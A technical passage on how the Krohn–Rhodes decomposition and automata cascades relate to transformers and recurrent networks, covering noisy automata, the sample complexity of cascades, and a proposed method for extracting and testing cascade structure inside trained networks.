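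Egri-Nagy answers a similar objection by pointing out that any real input has a limited length, so a finite machine is enough in practice. Such a machine can be enormous, since copying 100 bits takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. But its cascade can be fairly small, because 100 flip-flops can store the string and a similar number can track the position.

The same saving is possible with brackets. With two types of bracket nested up to 20 deep, there are 2,097,151 possible stacks of open brackets. A cascade can store the depth in 20 flip-flops, since the depth changes like the position of an agent on a line of 21 squares. Another 20 flip-flops can store the types of the open brackets. The theorem can therefore give a compact description of a machine that is far too large to write out.

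Doubling the maximum nesting depth still roughly doubles the number of flip-flops in the description. A transformer can copy a string using the same rule at any length. For example, if no symbol repeats in the string, it can attend to the previous occurrence of the current symbol and read the symbol after it. A list of flip-flops that grows with the length doesn't show how simple this rule is. Mathematicians have extended the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to infinite semigroups, but the results about network depth rely on the finite version.

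### Approximate machines

Trained networks make mistakes, and a small mistake can completely change a semigroup. For example, the semigroup of a counter modulo 1,000 is a group. If one of the counter's 1,000 transitions is wrong, so that adding one to 999 gives 999 instead of 0, the semigroup becomes aperiodic, because the counter eventually gets stuck at 999.

One reply is to include the errors in the algebra. *A Prime Decomposition of Probabilistic Automata* (2015) extends the decomposition to machines with random transitions. DeDeo separates a noisy automaton into a random part and a deterministic part, and shows that noise can enrich the groups on short timescales. For example, if a counter modulo 3 occasionally swaps two of its states by mistake, its group is S3. Over longer times, noise combined with irreversible steps destroys these structures.

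A semigroup decomposition shows little about how much information survives. Suppose each toggle of a parity counter has a 1% chance of failing. "Toggle" and "do nothing" still generate the group C2, so the decomposition is the same as without noise, but after 100 toggles the counter is right only about 57% of the time.

Random faults are also a poor model of trained networks. A network usually makes the same mistake whenever it reads the same string, and the errors of transformers trained on parity depended on how rare the running total was. A better reply is to ask how accurately a decomposition predicts the network's behaviour over a given range of inputs. A network that makes errors can still match part of a decomposition, as He and colleagues' transformers seemed to do on A4 × C5.

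### Do cascades need fewer examples?

A decomposition might also help learning by restricting the machines that a learner has to consider. In *Automata Cascades*, Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo (2022) calculated the *sample complexity* of cascades, the number of examples sufficient to choose a nearly optimal machine from a given class with high probability.

The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary automaton with n states and k input letters grows in proportion to k · n · log n. A system of 20 independent on/off parts has about a million states, so learning it as an ordinary automaton would require a huge number of examples.

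For cascades, Ronca and colleagues count the possible machines. If a class F is finite, a number of examples proportional to log |F| is enough for a fixed error and confidence. To specify a cascade of d components, one chooses each component's type, which earlier components it reads, and how it responds to them. The numbers of choices multiply, so their logarithms add. If each component reads only a few others and has a fixed set of possible types and responses, log |F| is O(d log d).

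The main example is an agent in a game like Minecraft that has to build a bridge. It must collect wood, iron and fire in any order, or get steel, and then use a factory. Five flip-flops are enough, one for each event. In the general version with d tasks, the smallest automaton has at least on the order of 2^d states, but O(d²) examples are enough. The bound is d² rather than d log d because a component may depend on many of the tasks. If the agent needs 13 pieces of wood and five of iron, or seven of steel, counters replace some of the flip-flops. The cascade hardly changes, but it corresponds to an automaton with more than 700 states.

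A decomposition shortens a machine's description only if each component takes input from few of the others. If a component can respond to m binary signals in any way, specifying its response takes 2^m bits, which is 1,024 for ten signals. Decomposition also doesn't shorten the description of machines that have only very large cascades.

It's also not clear that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem explains the saving. For finite classes, the same counting argument works even if the components can feed back into each other, because each one still has a limited number of possible sources and responses. The saving depends on the machine having a short description. The theorem guarantees that every automaton has a cascade, but not that the cascade is short.

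The calculation assumes that the learner can search the whole class for the best machine, and Ronca and colleagues leave learning algorithms to future work. They mention an existing algorithm that learns by querying the target machine, for machines that run side by side without reading each other. In some cases it needs exponentially fewer queries than an algorithm that ignores the parts. Diagonal state-space models trained by gradient descent, however, failed to learn a two-layer cascade for S3 that they could represent. The bound also assumes that test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, so it doesn't guarantee success on longer ones.

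### How to look for a decomposition inside a network

A direct test would compare the parts of a cascade with the variables inside a trained network. It would have four steps.

1. *Extract an automaton.* Run the network on many strings, group similar hidden vectors into states, and record where each input sends each state. If one input sends vectors in the same group to different groups, split the group. Then check the automaton's predictions on new strings.
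2. *Minimise it.* Merge any two states that give the same outputs for every possible continuation.
3. *Decompose it.* SgpDec, a package that Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv wrote for the algebra system GAP, can do this with the holonomy method. It needs only a list of where each input sends each state.
4. *Intervene.* Find directions in the hidden vectors that correspond to the cascade's coordinates, change one of them, and check whether the rest of the network responds as the cascade predicts.

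None of the studies of trained networks in the earlier sections did all of this, but some did parts of it. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a method for extracting automata from recurrent networks. Zhang and colleagues matched neurons to an automaton's states, and Li, Guo and Andreas intervened on internal vectors. DeDeo used SgpDec, but on circuits with known transitions. Combining these steps seems feasible with existing tools, at least for small recurrent networks.

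Minimising the automaton removes the differences between algorithms that the test is meant to find, so the researchers should also keep the original automaton. For the toggle-and-reset machine, the minimal version has two states, while a network that runs the cascade should have four, one for each combination of p and m. Extra states might also be duplicates, so their number alone doesn't show which algorithm the network runs.

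The toggle-and-reset machine is a good first case because p contains information about old toggles that the task doesn't require. The researchers could train a probe to read p from the hidden vectors, using labels computed from the whole input string rather than from the current state. If the probe succeeds after several resets, the network still has the old information. To find out whether the network uses it, they could flip one coordinate at a time in a recurrent network and compare the result with an unaltered run. The cascade predicts the following:

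| Change | Output before the next "set to 0" | p after it | m after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse p | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| Reverse m | reversed | unchanged | unchanged |
| Reverse both | unchanged | reversed | reversed |

The first two rows have the same outputs at every step because the next "set to 0" corrects both. The difference shows only in the internal variables. Changes to p affect m, but never the reverse, which is the one-way dependence that defines a cascade. As a control, the researchers could repeat the test with random directions in the hidden vectors.

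Transformers would need a different intervention. They don't pass a hidden vector from one position to the next, so a later position can recompute p from the original inputs, without the change. The researchers would have to alter p at every later position in the layer that computes it. To reverse m, they would also have to alter p at the latest reset, because the kind of transformer that Liu and colleagues constructed gets m by looking up p there.

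If the probe can't find p after a reset but the outputs are still correct, the network isn't running this cascade. It might be using the two-state machine directly, as a single component that can both toggle and reset. The holonomy method leaves that component whole, while the full Krohn–Rhodes decomposition splits it into parts that this network wouldn't contain.
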